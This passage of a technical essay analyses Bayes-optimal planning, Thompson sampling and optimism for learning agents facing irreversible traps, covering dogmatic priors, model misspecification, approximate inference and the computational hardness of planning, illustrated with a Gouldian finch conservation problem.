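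The experiments did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, but we can work out what one would do. At the start, the agents considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. If an agent sees only walls from a distance, as in the original software, its first step onto an unknown tile is worth at most 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 0.75 = −6.9 per step, while standing still is worth 0. A Bayes-optimal agent that may stand still would therefore never leave its first tile, so it would avoid traps but earn nothing.

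## How the choice of hypotheses and prior changes behaviour

The Bayes-optimal agent in the maze stands still forever because its prior makes each unknown tile a trap with probability 1/4, and this policy is only as sensible as that number. Thompson sampling also depends on the prior, as well as on how the designer divides the agent's uncertainty into separate hypotheses. That division makes no difference to the Bayes-optimal policy.

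### One mixture, several sets of hypotheses

In Kosoy's example, an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A leads to a good outcome forever with probability 0.7 and to a bad one forever otherwise. Action B leads to each with probability 0.5. Let the good outcome be worth 1 and the bad one 0.

The Bayes-optimal policy takes A, which is worth 0.70. It needs only the mixture, and these four numbers are the whole mixture.

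Thompson sampling also takes A if the agent has a single hypothesis containing the four probabilities, since every draw returns that hypothesis. The designer may instead assume that both outcomes are already settled but unknown to the agent. If the outcomes are independent, this gives four deterministic hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| A good, B good | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | tie |
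| A good, B bad | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | A |
| A bad, B good | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | B |
| A bad, B bad | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | tie |

If the agent breaks ties with a fair coin, it takes A with probability

$$0.35 + \tfrac12(0.35+0.15) = 0.60.$$

The draw carries no information about which hypothesis is true, so A still succeeds 70% of the time when the agent takes it, and B 50%. The agent succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. (Independence turns out not to matter. With fair tie-breaking, the agent takes A with probability 0.6 however the two outcomes are correlated.)

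The designer could also treat only one of the two outcomes as settled and the other as a chance event. All these divisions average to the same mixture, but the agent's probability of success differs between them.

| Outcomes settled in advance | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A's only | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| B's only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
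| both | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

An optimistic agent does worst when each hypothesis fixes B's outcome but not A's. B is then certain to succeed under at least one hypothesis, while no hypothesis gives A more than 0.7, so the agent takes B.

Aslanides and colleagues make a distinction that explains the table. In the mixture $\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$, they use "uncertainty" for the agent's weights $w_\nu$ and "noise" for the probabilities $\nu(e)$ within each hypothesis. All three rules average over the noise, but only the Bayes-optimal policy also averages over the uncertainty. Thompson sampling instead samples one hypothesis according to the weights, and optimism picks the most favourable hypothesis. Moving a coin flip from noise to uncertainty therefore changes what Thompson sampling and optimism do.

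It also changes the regret. If neither outcome is settled, even an agent that knows the true environment can succeed with probability at most 0.70, so taking A has no regret even when it ends badly. If both are settled, a fully informed agent succeeds whenever at least one action is good, which has probability 0.85, so the Bayes-optimal agent has an average regret of 0.15 per step. Kosoy concludes that whether a class of environments contains traps, in the sense that matters for learning, depends on how we organize our uncertainty. For example, if quantum events seem random but follow a deeper deterministic theory, a gamble that is reasonable to someone who knows only quantum mechanics could look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory.

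The divisions make the same predictions here only because the agent chooses once. With restarts, their predictions would differ. If A's outcome is fixed in advance, a second try gives the same result as the first, but if it is a chance event, A has a 70% chance of success on every try. An agent without restarts never gets the data to distinguish these cases, so the designer's choice of division determines how the agent behaves.

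### Putting the mixture among the hypotheses

A designer can exploit this dependence. Leike and colleagues point out that if the class of hypotheses contains the mixture $\xi$ itself, the designer can give $\xi$ a prior probability as close to 1 as desired. Let that probability be $1-\delta$, and spread the remaining $\delta$ over the original hypotheses in their old proportions. The overall mixture is then

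$$(1-\delta)\,\xi+\delta\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu=\xi ,$$

the same as before. The weight of $\xi$ also never changes, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by $\xi(h)/\xi(h)=1$. At every draw, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, it takes A in Kosoy's example with probability 0.98 and succeeds with probability 0.696.

This removes most of the computational advantage of Thompson sampling. The agent now draws $\xi$ 95% of the time, and finding the best policy for $\xi$ requires solving the full Bayes-adaptive problem. In the 10 × 10 maze, the hundredfold reduction in planning computation would disappear in nearly every draw.

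It also doesn't remove the danger, though it delays it considerably. With the fatal button at $p=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the agent presses only when it draws one of the original hypotheses and that hypothesis is "good", which happens on average once in 10,000 draws. After 10,000 draws, the probability that the agent is dead is still 0.63.

A designer who knows which danger to worry about can merge "the button is good" and "the button is fatal" into one hypothesis, under which the button kills with probability $p$. A Thompson sampler then weighs that risk as a Bayes-optimal agent would, but still samples hypotheses about everything else. This compromise takes less computation than full Bayes-optimal planning, but it doesn't protect against dangers the designer has not thought of.

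### A prior that threatens hell

The Bayes-optimal policy doesn't depend on the division, but a bad enough prior can make any policy Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using what they call the dogmatic prior.

Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can carry out, however foolish, and any mixture $\xi$ that gives positive weight to every computable environment. Now construct an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities in $\xi$. From the first deviation onwards, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

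$$\xi'=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi .$$

Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new prior meets the same formal requirement as the old one.

$\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. The probability of hell after a deviation therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards are at most 1, so deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the probability of hell is 0.952 and a deviation is worth at most 0.048, so an agent that gets 0.1 per step from $\pi$ never deviates and never learns that it could get 1.

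The agent can get evidence against hell only by deviating. This is the same situation as the fatal button with $p=0.952$ and no safe test, and given its beliefs, the agent is right not to deviate. A Bayes-optimal agent avoids an imaginary trap by the same reasoning that saves it from a real one, and it cannot tell which kind it faces without deviating.

Leike and Hutter give examples in ordinary tasks. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. In a bandit, such a prior can keep the agent on any arm with a positive expected reward, and in an MDP, in any loop that yields positive reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected in the prediction task, because predicted future punishment doesn't influence its choices. Hutter's result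 for the class of ergodic MDPs still holds, whatever the prior.

The original construction needs a hypothesis class that contains the mixture. Leike later removed this requirement by giving each hypothesis a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The new prior gives each twin far more weight than the hypothesis it copies.

The dogmatic prior can make an agent reckless as well as too cautious, because it deters the agent from deviating from $\pi$ even when $\pi$ is reckless. If $\pi$ presses a dangerous button at step ten, an agent with this prior will usually press it too, because it judges refusing to be more dangerous.

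### What escape risks

Thompson sampling avoids this problem because its asymptotic optimality holds for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight. In a simplified example with two hypotheses, obeying $\pi$ gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and deviating leads either to hell, with probability 20/21, or to a reward of 1 forever. A Thompson sampler that redraws a hypothesis at every step deviates with probability 1/21 each time, so it has a 99% chance of deviating within a hundred steps. If the hell hypothesis is false, the first reward of 1 permanently rules it out.

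At $\gamma=0.99$, the values are as follows.

| | Hell is imaginary | Hell is real |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.850 | 0.017 |

By the agent's own beliefs, Thompson sampling is the worse choice, worth 0.056 on average. But it does better if hell is real in fewer than 90% of such cases, because it sometimes acts against the prior. It does so just as often when the prior is right, so the choice between the rules depends on how far we trust the prior.

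*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, treats the dogmatic prior as a problem of too little exploration and recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy. It does not mention the danger of exploring. Leike and Hutter did, noting that an agent with an exploration component such as BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

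A limited period of forced exploration may not help either. A comment in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that a bad prior can contain environments that the agent can't rule out during this period but that cause a disaster later. For example, 999 steps of free experimentation couldn't rule out an environment that punishes any deviation after step 1,000 with hell.

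Hypotheses that predict catastrophe can also be useful. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately give a Bayesian agent hypotheses with rewards as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has learned to expect 0.9 per step from familiar behaviour, and a new scheme would bring 1 per step at best and permanent disaster at worst. If the worst possible reward is 0, the agent will try the scheme as long as it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10%. With $L=100$, that chance must be below 0.1/101, about one in a thousand.

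Unlike the dogmatic prior, this prior doesn't tie the agent to a policy chosen in advance. After a long record of good rewards, the agent becomes less cautious in familiar situations but stays cautious where something unprecedented might follow. It would still miss good strategies that it had never tried, so Ebtekar and Cohen have trusted mentors take over at random, increasingly rare times. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost all times. The safety comes from the mentors' knowledge as well as from the prior.

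### Can evidence from elsewhere rule out a false trap?

One reply to Leike and Hutter is that a reasonable prior would contain few such threats, and that what the agent learns elsewhere would rule out most of them. A world in which lifting one's left arm leads to hell needs an additional physical law that applies only to that action. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, each extra bit of description halves the probability. To remain a problem as the agent learns, the threatening hypothesis must also agree with the safe one about everything except the forbidden action. Real dangers are seldom so isolated. People can learn what a nuclear arsenal would do from models and from small tests in uninhabited areas. If a very powerful particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum, the physics responsible would presumably have detectable effects at lower energies too.

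Preferring simple hypotheses gives limited protection against a dogmatic prior, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language used to measure it. Leike and Hutter calculate how many extra bits programs need when translated between the original language and one that produces a dogmatic prior. Translating into the new language adds at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, which is 5 bits for $\varepsilon=0.05$. Translating back adds a number of bits that grows with the complexity of the policy $\pi$ and of $\varepsilon$. Both numbers can be small for a policy as simple as "do nothing", so a rule against languages that are hard to translate into one another would not reliably exclude the dogmatic prior.

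Kosoy also objects to the second half of the reply, because the experiment that would settle the question may itself cause a catastrophe. For example, surviving the far future of the universe might require triggering a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and predicting the result might require high-energy experiments that could set off an uncontrolled one.

Kosoy's other objection is that a broad prior includes fairly simple hypotheses that predict everything correctly up to some critical decision, then make predictions chosen to manipulate the agent. No evidence from before that decision counts against these hypotheses, however varied it is.

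The reply works well for dangers that follow from general laws, because evidence of such laws appears in many places. But it assumes that the agent looks for this evidence, which a Thompson sampler doesn't do. It also fails for hypotheses that differ from the truth at a single point, where the agent has only its prior to go on. Kosoy doubts that anyone can design an agent that deals with every trap, and proposes instead to aim for one that is optimal according to our own posterior.

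### When no hypothesis is true

All of this assumes that the truth is somewhere among the hypotheses. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling when it is not. In their simplest case there are two actions and two hypotheses, $\nu$ and $\gamma$, which disagree about the best action. For each action $i$, they calculate how much the data it produces favour $\nu$ over $\gamma$ on average:

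$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\nu(R\mid i)-\log f_\gamma(R\mid i)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the probability density that a hypothesis assigns to the reward $R$, and the average is over the true distribution. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, $\nu$ gains weight when the agent takes action $i$. Suppose $\nu$ recommends action 1 and $\gamma$ recommends action 2.

| Signs | What happens to the posterior |
|---|---|
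| $\Delta_1>0>\Delta_2$ (self-confirming) | settles on one hypothesis, and early luck decides which |
| $\Delta_1,\Delta_2$ both positive or both negative (uniform dominance) | settles on the hypothesis that fits better |
| $\Delta_1<0<\Delta_2$ (self-defeating) | never settles |

Their example is a shop that sets prices while misjudging how strongly customers react to them. We can give a numerical example of the self-defeating case. Suppose true demand at price $p$ is $15-2p$ plus noise, but the shop believes it is either $12-p$ (the optimistic hypothesis) or $8-p$ (the pessimistic one), for which the best prices are 6 and 4. At a price of 6, the hypotheses predict sales of 6 and 2 units, and the shop sells about 3. This favours the pessimistic hypothesis, under which the best price is 4. At that price, the hypotheses predict sales of 8 and 4 units, and the shop sells about 7, which favours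 the optimistic one. With noise of variance 1, $\Delta$ is −4 at the high price and +4 at the low one, so in the long run the shop charges each price half the time. Its average revenue is 23, but it could earn 28 by always charging 4.

Dai and colleagues' model has no irreversible outcomes, but we can add one. Suppose that each use of the high price has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the shop, and that neither hypothesis includes this risk, so it never influences the shop's choice of price. In the self-defeating case, the shop uses the high price about 5,000 times in 10,000 periods and has about a 0.7% chance of surviving. If the two hypotheses were self-confirming instead, the shop would settle on one price, and its survival would depend mainly on which one. Under uniform dominance, its survival would depend on whether the safe price was the best choice under the better-fitting hypothesis.

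The persistent oscillation may be less common in practice. Dai and colleagues find that with many hypotheses, the conditions for oscillation among all of them are harder to meet, and the posterior more often settles on one or a few.

If every hypothesis describes the button as good, all three rules, including the Bayes-optimal policy, press it at once. The rules differ only in how they handle dangers that are in the hypotheses. Updating by Bayes' rule can't add a missing danger afterwards, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. An observation that nearly refutes every hypothesis only moves probability to the one that fits least badly.

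### Small errors in the posterior

An agent can also have the right hypotheses and get their probabilities slightly wrong. In large problems it has to approximate the posterior, and Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that even a small constant error can make regret grow in proportion to time. They measure the error with a family of distances between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

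$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_\nu P(\nu)\log\frac{P(\nu)}{Q(\nu)} .$$

Let $P$ be the true posterior and $Q$ the approximation from which the agent draws. Even when $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is small, $Q$ can give too much weight to a very unlikely hypothesis. Suppose the probability that a button is good is one in a million under $P$ but one in a hundred under $Q$. The divergence is only about 0.01, but the agent's chance of pressing the button within a hundred draws rises from 0.01% to 63%. Phan and colleagues prove that in bandits, an agent using such an approximation can keep choosing the worse arm with constant probability forever.

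Variational inference, a popular method, tries to make $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ small, but this still allows $Q$ to leave out a hypothesis. Dropping a fatal hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.01 again gives a divergence of only 0.01. This hardly affects a Thompson sampler, which would have pressed in 99% of draws anyway, but it matters far more to a Bayes-optimal planner facing a large loss. With the loss of 1,000 considered earlier, the planner should refuse any risk above 0.0005, but it presses if the fatal hypothesis has been dropped. In the bandits that Phan and colleagues study, an error in this direction can stop the agent from ever trying the better arm, so it never collects the data that would correct its beliefs. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) likewise starts from the finding that bounding only one of these distances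 doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

If a catastrophe is missing only from the approximation, the true posterior still includes it, so a better approximation could restore it. Phan and colleagues propose a different fix for errors of omission. At step $t$ the agent picks an arm at random with probability $p_t$, where $p_t$ shrinks to zero but $\sum_t p_t$ is infinite. The agent then tries every arm infinitely often, and under their assumptions its regret becomes sublinear. In a bandit without traps, this works however large the constant error is. But if one of two arms is fatal and $p_t=1/t$, the agent has about a 0.06% chance of getting through a million steps without picking the fatal arm in one of these random draws.

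## An endangered finch and the cost of exact Bayes-optimal planning

We could work out the Bayes-optimal policy for the pond and the button by hand. Larger problems need a computer, and some are too hard for a computer to solve exactly even with only two states and four actions. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) describes one such problem, managing the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia.

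Badly managed fire and grazing have damaged the finch's habitat, and feral cats prey on it, but nobody knows how the population will respond to each remedy. With a more common species, managers could try different measures on several similar populations and compare the results. Such an experiment may be impossible for a threatened species, so they have to learn while managing the population they are trying to save. Ecologists call this adaptive management. According to teaching slides from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, the US Fish and Wildlife Service began setting hunting quotas for mallards this way in the mid-1990s.

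### Four experts, four hypotheses

Each year the managers see whether the population's chance of persisting is low or high, and choose one of four actions: do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control cats, or provide nesting boxes. A year in the high state is worth 20 and a year in the low state 0, and every action except doing nothing subtracts 5. Four experts each supplied a complete set of transition probabilities. Chadès and colleagues assume that one expert is right and that the truth doesn't change over time, and they start by giving each expert an equal probability of being right.

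They call this a hidden model MDP. It is a BAMDP with finitely many hypotheses, here four, and each state combines the visible condition of the population with the probability the managers give each expert of being right. It is also a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which an agent sees only part of the current state. The only hidden part is which expert is right.

After each year, the managers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the experts. Chadès and colleagues don't print the experts' probabilities, but the NIMBioS slides include four sets of numbers for the same problem. Suppose the population is in the high state and the managers do nothing for a year.

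| Model | Probability of staying high | Belief if it stays high | Belief if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.182 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.364 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.278 |

If the population stays high, model 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.55 = 0.364, where 0.55 is the probability that the mixture gave to this result. Models 1 and 4 make the same prediction, so their relative weight doesn't change. (The numbers are probably placeholders. In the slides, all four models agree about the other three actions, although the experts disagreed about them.)

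The model has no absorbing extinction state. Its only states are low and high, and every transition probability in the slides lies strictly between 0 and 1. Even without management, a low population has at least a 0.06 probability of recovering each year, so it recovers within about 17 years on average. Because this population can't die out as a real one can, the finch problem shows how much computation exact planning takes, but not how to handle traps. Adding a third state, "extinct", would create a trap without changing the method of calculation.

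### What the solvers managed

A five-year plan specifies a first action, then an action for each of the two states that may follow, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decisions with four options each, or about $4.6\times10^{18}$ possible plans. Each plan has one value under each hypothesis, and its overall value is the average of these, weighted by the managers' beliefs. An exact solver can therefore discard every plan that isn't the best for any belief. It stores the values of each remaining plan as a list of numbers called an α-vector.

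Chadès and colleagues ran five solvers on a computer with 3.45 GB of memory. They also tried a larger version of the problem, with two experts and 81 states, that modelled how dingoes, cats and two species of finch affect one another.

| Solver | 2 states, 4 hypotheses | 81 states, 2 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental Pruning (exact) | 5 steps, 3,753 vectors, 349 s | 4 steps, 1,181 vectors, 704 s |
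| MO-IP (exact) | 5 steps, 2,052 vectors, 107 s | 4 steps, 218 vectors, 0.59 s |
| Grid of beliefs | 26 steps, error 1.28 after 1,831 s | 23 steps, error 3.84 after 1,849 s |
| SARSOP | error 0.066 after 1,831 s | error below 0.001 after 423 s |
| MO-SARSOP | error 0.055 after 1,831 s | error below 0.001 after 19 s |

The error is the difference between the last two rounds of value estimates. The two "MO" solvers use the fact that the managers see the population's state and are uncertain only about the hypothesis. For the larger problem, this made the exact calculation more than a thousand times as fast. On the original problem, Incremental Pruning ran out of memory after five steps, while the approximate solvers produced a usable policy within half an hour. The 81-state problem was much easier for MO-SARSOP to solve than the two-state one, probably because the 81-state problem involved only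 two hypotheses.

The resulting policy starts with fire and grazing management, which two of the experts favour. In a simulation where Expert 3 was right, the managers at first came to believe Expert 2 and spent several years on cat control and fire management before they settled on nesting boxes. When one of the two experts who favour fire management was right, the managers chose the best action but had trouble telling which one was right. They had little reason to find out, because the answer would hardly have changed what they did.

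### How beliefs multiply

Managers who don't trust any expert can treat the transition probabilities as unknown. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, which the agent updates by counting how often each transition has occurred (Pascal, Akian and colleagues, 2021, *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*). The belief state is then a table of counts, with 16 entries for two states and four actions, and every additional step produces new tables.

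| Steps | Possible histories | Distinct tables of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 5,736 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 895,202 |
| 20 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 559 million |

There are fewer tables than histories because the order of events doesn't matter. For an MDP of fixed size, the number of tables grows only as a power of the horizon, but that power is 14 for the finch problem and 390 for an MDP with ten states and four actions.

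The counts also determine the managers' beliefs about the four experts, so the table gives an upper limit on the number of beliefs in the original problem too. A planner that starts from one known belief could look ten years ahead with fewer than a million beliefs at the deepest level, which a modern computer can handle. Incremental Pruning failed at a much shorter horizon partly because it computes the best plan for every possible starting belief.

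Another approach is to round beliefs to a grid. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) starts its analysis from a very fine grid, because standard planning algorithms need a finite number of states. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 possible beliefs for two hypotheses, 176,851 for four and about 4 trillion for ten.

### Why choosing questions is hard

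Chadès and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists think no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

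The problem belongs to PSPACE because a planner can search the tree of possible futures one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and reusing that memory for the next. In the finch problem this takes little memory, but the tree has $8^{20}$ branches after 20 steps.

They show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by translating another problem, State Disambiguation, into it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) introduced State Disambiguation in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a robot at the edge of a gap in the floor. The gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each with probability 1/3. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any other attempt destroys the robot, which counts as an infinite loss. The robot can run each of three tests once.

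| Test | Consistent with "yes" | Consistent with "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot inside a building? | staircase | all three |
| Does a dropped object make a sound? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | all three |

If both answers are consistent with the truth, each comes up half the time. With time for only one test, the robot should check whether it is in a building. If the gap is a staircase, this test identifies it half the time, so the test is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. The other two tests are worth nothing alone, because neither can identify the gap with certainty.

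If the robot has time for two tests, it should drop the object first. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is in a building. If it doesn't, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan identifies a staircase half the time and a hole a quarter of the time, so it is worth 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. Any plan that starts with a different test is worth at most 1/3. Dropping the object is therefore the best first test of two, even though it would be useless as the only test. A planner can't rate tests one by one, because the value of each depends on what the robot will test next and on the results.

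The other two rules never run a test, for the reason given earlier in the button example. An optimistic robot assumes a staircase and climbs down, which destroys it with probability 2/3. A Thompson sampler draws "canyon" with probability 1/3 and walks away. Otherwise it acts on a guess that is wrong with probability 2/3, so it has a 4/9 probability of being destroyed on its first draw.

The general State Disambiguation problem can have any number of possible worlds and questions. An agent may ask at most $N$ questions, and it earns a reward only when it identifies the true world with certainty. The problem is to decide whether the agent can reach a given expected reward. Translating this problem into a hidden model MDP takes four steps.

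1. Each possible world becomes a hypothesis, and all hypotheses start with the same probability.
2. Each possible answer becomes a visible state.
3. The actions are to ask a question or to name a world. A question moves the agent at random to one of the answers consistent with the true hypothesis.
4. The horizon allows $N$ questions and then one final action. Naming the right world at the end earns its reward, and naming the wrong one brings a penalty.

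A policy for the new problem is then a strategy for asking questions, so an algorithm that solves every hidden model MDP also solves State Disambiguation. The printed proof needs a small repair, because it penalizes an agent that names no world as heavily as one that names the wrong world, and the penalty is too small to stop an agent that is fairly sure but not certain from guessing. Setting the reward for naming no world to 0 and making the penalty for a wrong answer large enough fixes both problems, so the theorem still holds.

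The remaining step is to show that State Disambiguation itself is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm start from a game, known to be PSPACE-complete, in which a player and a coin take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The player wants every clause to be true at the end. Their construction has one possible world for each clause, plus a special world that the agent hopes to identify. The agent sets a variable by choosing between two questions, and the random answer sets the coin's next variable. The question and answer together rule out exactly the worlds whose clauses are made true by either value.

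In the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or $y$)", the player sets $x$ and the coin sets $y$. If the special world is the true one, the question for "$x$ is true" rules out the first clause, and the answer also rules out the second if $y$ comes up true. The agent thus identifies the special world with probability 1/2, which is also the probability that the player wins. (Some extra worlds with large rewards force the agent to ask about the variables in the right order.) An algorithm that always found the best questions would therefore also play the game perfectly.

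Updating the beliefs takes only one multiplication per hypothesis and a division, but choosing the questions is NP-hard even when the answers aren't random. Suppose each question rules out a known set of worlds, and the agent wants to eliminate all worlds but one with $M$ questions. It then has to find $M$ sets that together cover all the other worlds, which is the NP-complete problem Set Cover. Random answers make planning even harder, because a complete plan needs a response to every possible sequence of answers and may be too long to write down.

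### One ordinary MDP per draw

A Thompson sampler avoids all this in the finch problem by drawing one expert and solving that expert's MDP. The best policy for a known MDP with constant discounting depends only on the current state, so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 fixed policies to compare. Pascal and colleagues report that solving an MDP with two states and $n$ actions takes time proportional to $\frac{n^2}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, and the time is polynomial for larger MDPs too. Adding hypotheses increases only the time needed to update beliefs.

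Kosoy remarked that, for a finite set of finite MDPs, PSRL runs in polynomial time but no polynomial algorithm finds the Bayes-optimal policy. Kosoy was not completely sure of the second claim, and suggested that the PCP theorem, a result used to show that approximation is hard, could be used to prove it. The theorem of Chadès and colleagues confirms the second claim for exact planning with a finite horizon, unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial algorithm. It doesn't settle whether a polynomial algorithm can find a good approximation.

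Pascal and colleagues go further and call the infinite-horizon problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, because POMDPs in general are undecidable over an infinite horizon. That doesn't follow, since a special case can be easier than the general problem. Even if the problem is undecidable, a planner that discounts the future can cut off its calculation at an effective horizon with little loss.

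### When the number of environments is fixed

Three papers from 2026 give more detail. They use the name "multi-environment MDP" for what Chadès and colleagues call a hidden model MDP, and each environment is one hypothesis.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, such as reaching a target or staying out of a trap forever. They distinguish two questions:

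- Can the agent achieve the goal with probability 1, or with a probability as close to 1 as we like? This is PSPACE-complete in general, but it takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed.
- What is the highest probability of success, to within a given tolerance? No polynomial algorithm can answer this even for two environments, unless P equals NP.

An agent facing a possible trap first needs to know whether it can be practically certain of avoiding the trap whichever hypothesis is true. A computer can check this quickly when there are only a handful of hypotheses. If the agent can't be that certain, it has to weigh one risk against another, which remains hard. So Kosoy's suspicion about approximation is right for goals of this kind, though the result doesn't directly cover discounted rewards.

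The approximation algorithm drops a hypothesis once its probability is small enough. This is nearly harmless here, because success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so changing the beliefs by $\varepsilon$ changes the best achievable value by at most $\varepsilon$. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the possible error is about 1,000 times as large, and the algorithm has to keep hypotheses that are much less probable to stay as accurate.

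*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) adds two complications. The agent sees the current state only partially, and the designer judges it by its result in the worst environment instead of averaging over a prior. The finite-horizon problem remains PSPACE-complete, but the optimal policy may have to randomize, which a Bayes-optimal policy never needs to do. For $n$ environments, a random choice among at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough. The agent chooses the probabilities to protect against the worst case, so they needn't match its beliefs as a Thompson sampler's do.

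Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, build on that result and examine which restrictions make the worst-case problem easier. If every environment is deterministic, the problem is only NP-complete. Any given plan then produces a single history in each environment, so the plan needs few branches and has a short description. The problem is also NP-complete if the agent observes nothing, because a plan is then a list of actions. But it is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees a distinct label for each state and the labels may differ between environments, even when all environments have the same dynamics. These results don't assume a fixed number of environments.

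### Independent arms

One important class of learning problems has an exact solution that is cheap to compute. In a bandit with independent arms, pulling one arm tells the agent nothing about the others and changes nothing about them. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that, with a constant discount factor, the Bayes-optimal agent can give each arm a number that depends only on that arm, and then always pull the arm with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the best discounted reward per discounted step that the agent can get from the arm alone if it may stop whenever it likes:

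$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t R_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]} ,$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which it stops.

Suppose an arm always pays 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise always pays 0. The agent should try it once and continue only if it pays, which gives

$$G=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-\gamma)} .$$

For $q=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the index is 0.917, although the arm's expected reward is only 0.1. An agent that can get 0.5 per step elsewhere should therefore try the arm, because it loses only one step's reward if the arm fails. With ten arms and 100 possible beliefs about each, planning for all the arms together means considering $100^{10}$ combinations of beliefs, whereas the index method requires solving ten separate problems with 100 beliefs each.

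The fatal button offers the same odds if $p=0.9$, and the Bayes-optimal agent does not press it. The index does not apply there because a fatal press also removes the safe action. Any arm that can trap the agent and spoil the other arms violates the independence assumption in the same way. The index doesn't help in the finch problem either, because each action changes the state of the population the managers will face when they choose their next action.

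### Hard cases and typical cases

PSPACE-completeness means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every hidden model MDP, if the usual conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE is true. Particular problems, or even most that people care about, may still be easy. The hard cases in the proof need many hypotheses and questions whose answers are useful only in the right combination. The finch managers have four hypotheses, and every year's result tells them something about the action they took. Chadès and colleagues cite an earlier result that MO-SARSOP can approximately solve problems with up to about 250,000 states in 20 to 30 minutes.

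The finch policy is also simpler than the solvers' output suggests. MO-SARSOP used 38,137 vectors, but *K-N-MOMDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2021) reduced the policies for the finch and for a programme against dengue fever to diagrams of four to six nodes, with little loss of value. The diagrams were meant to be readable for conservation managers. The method starts from a policy that a solver has already found, so it doesn't avoid the computation needed to find one.

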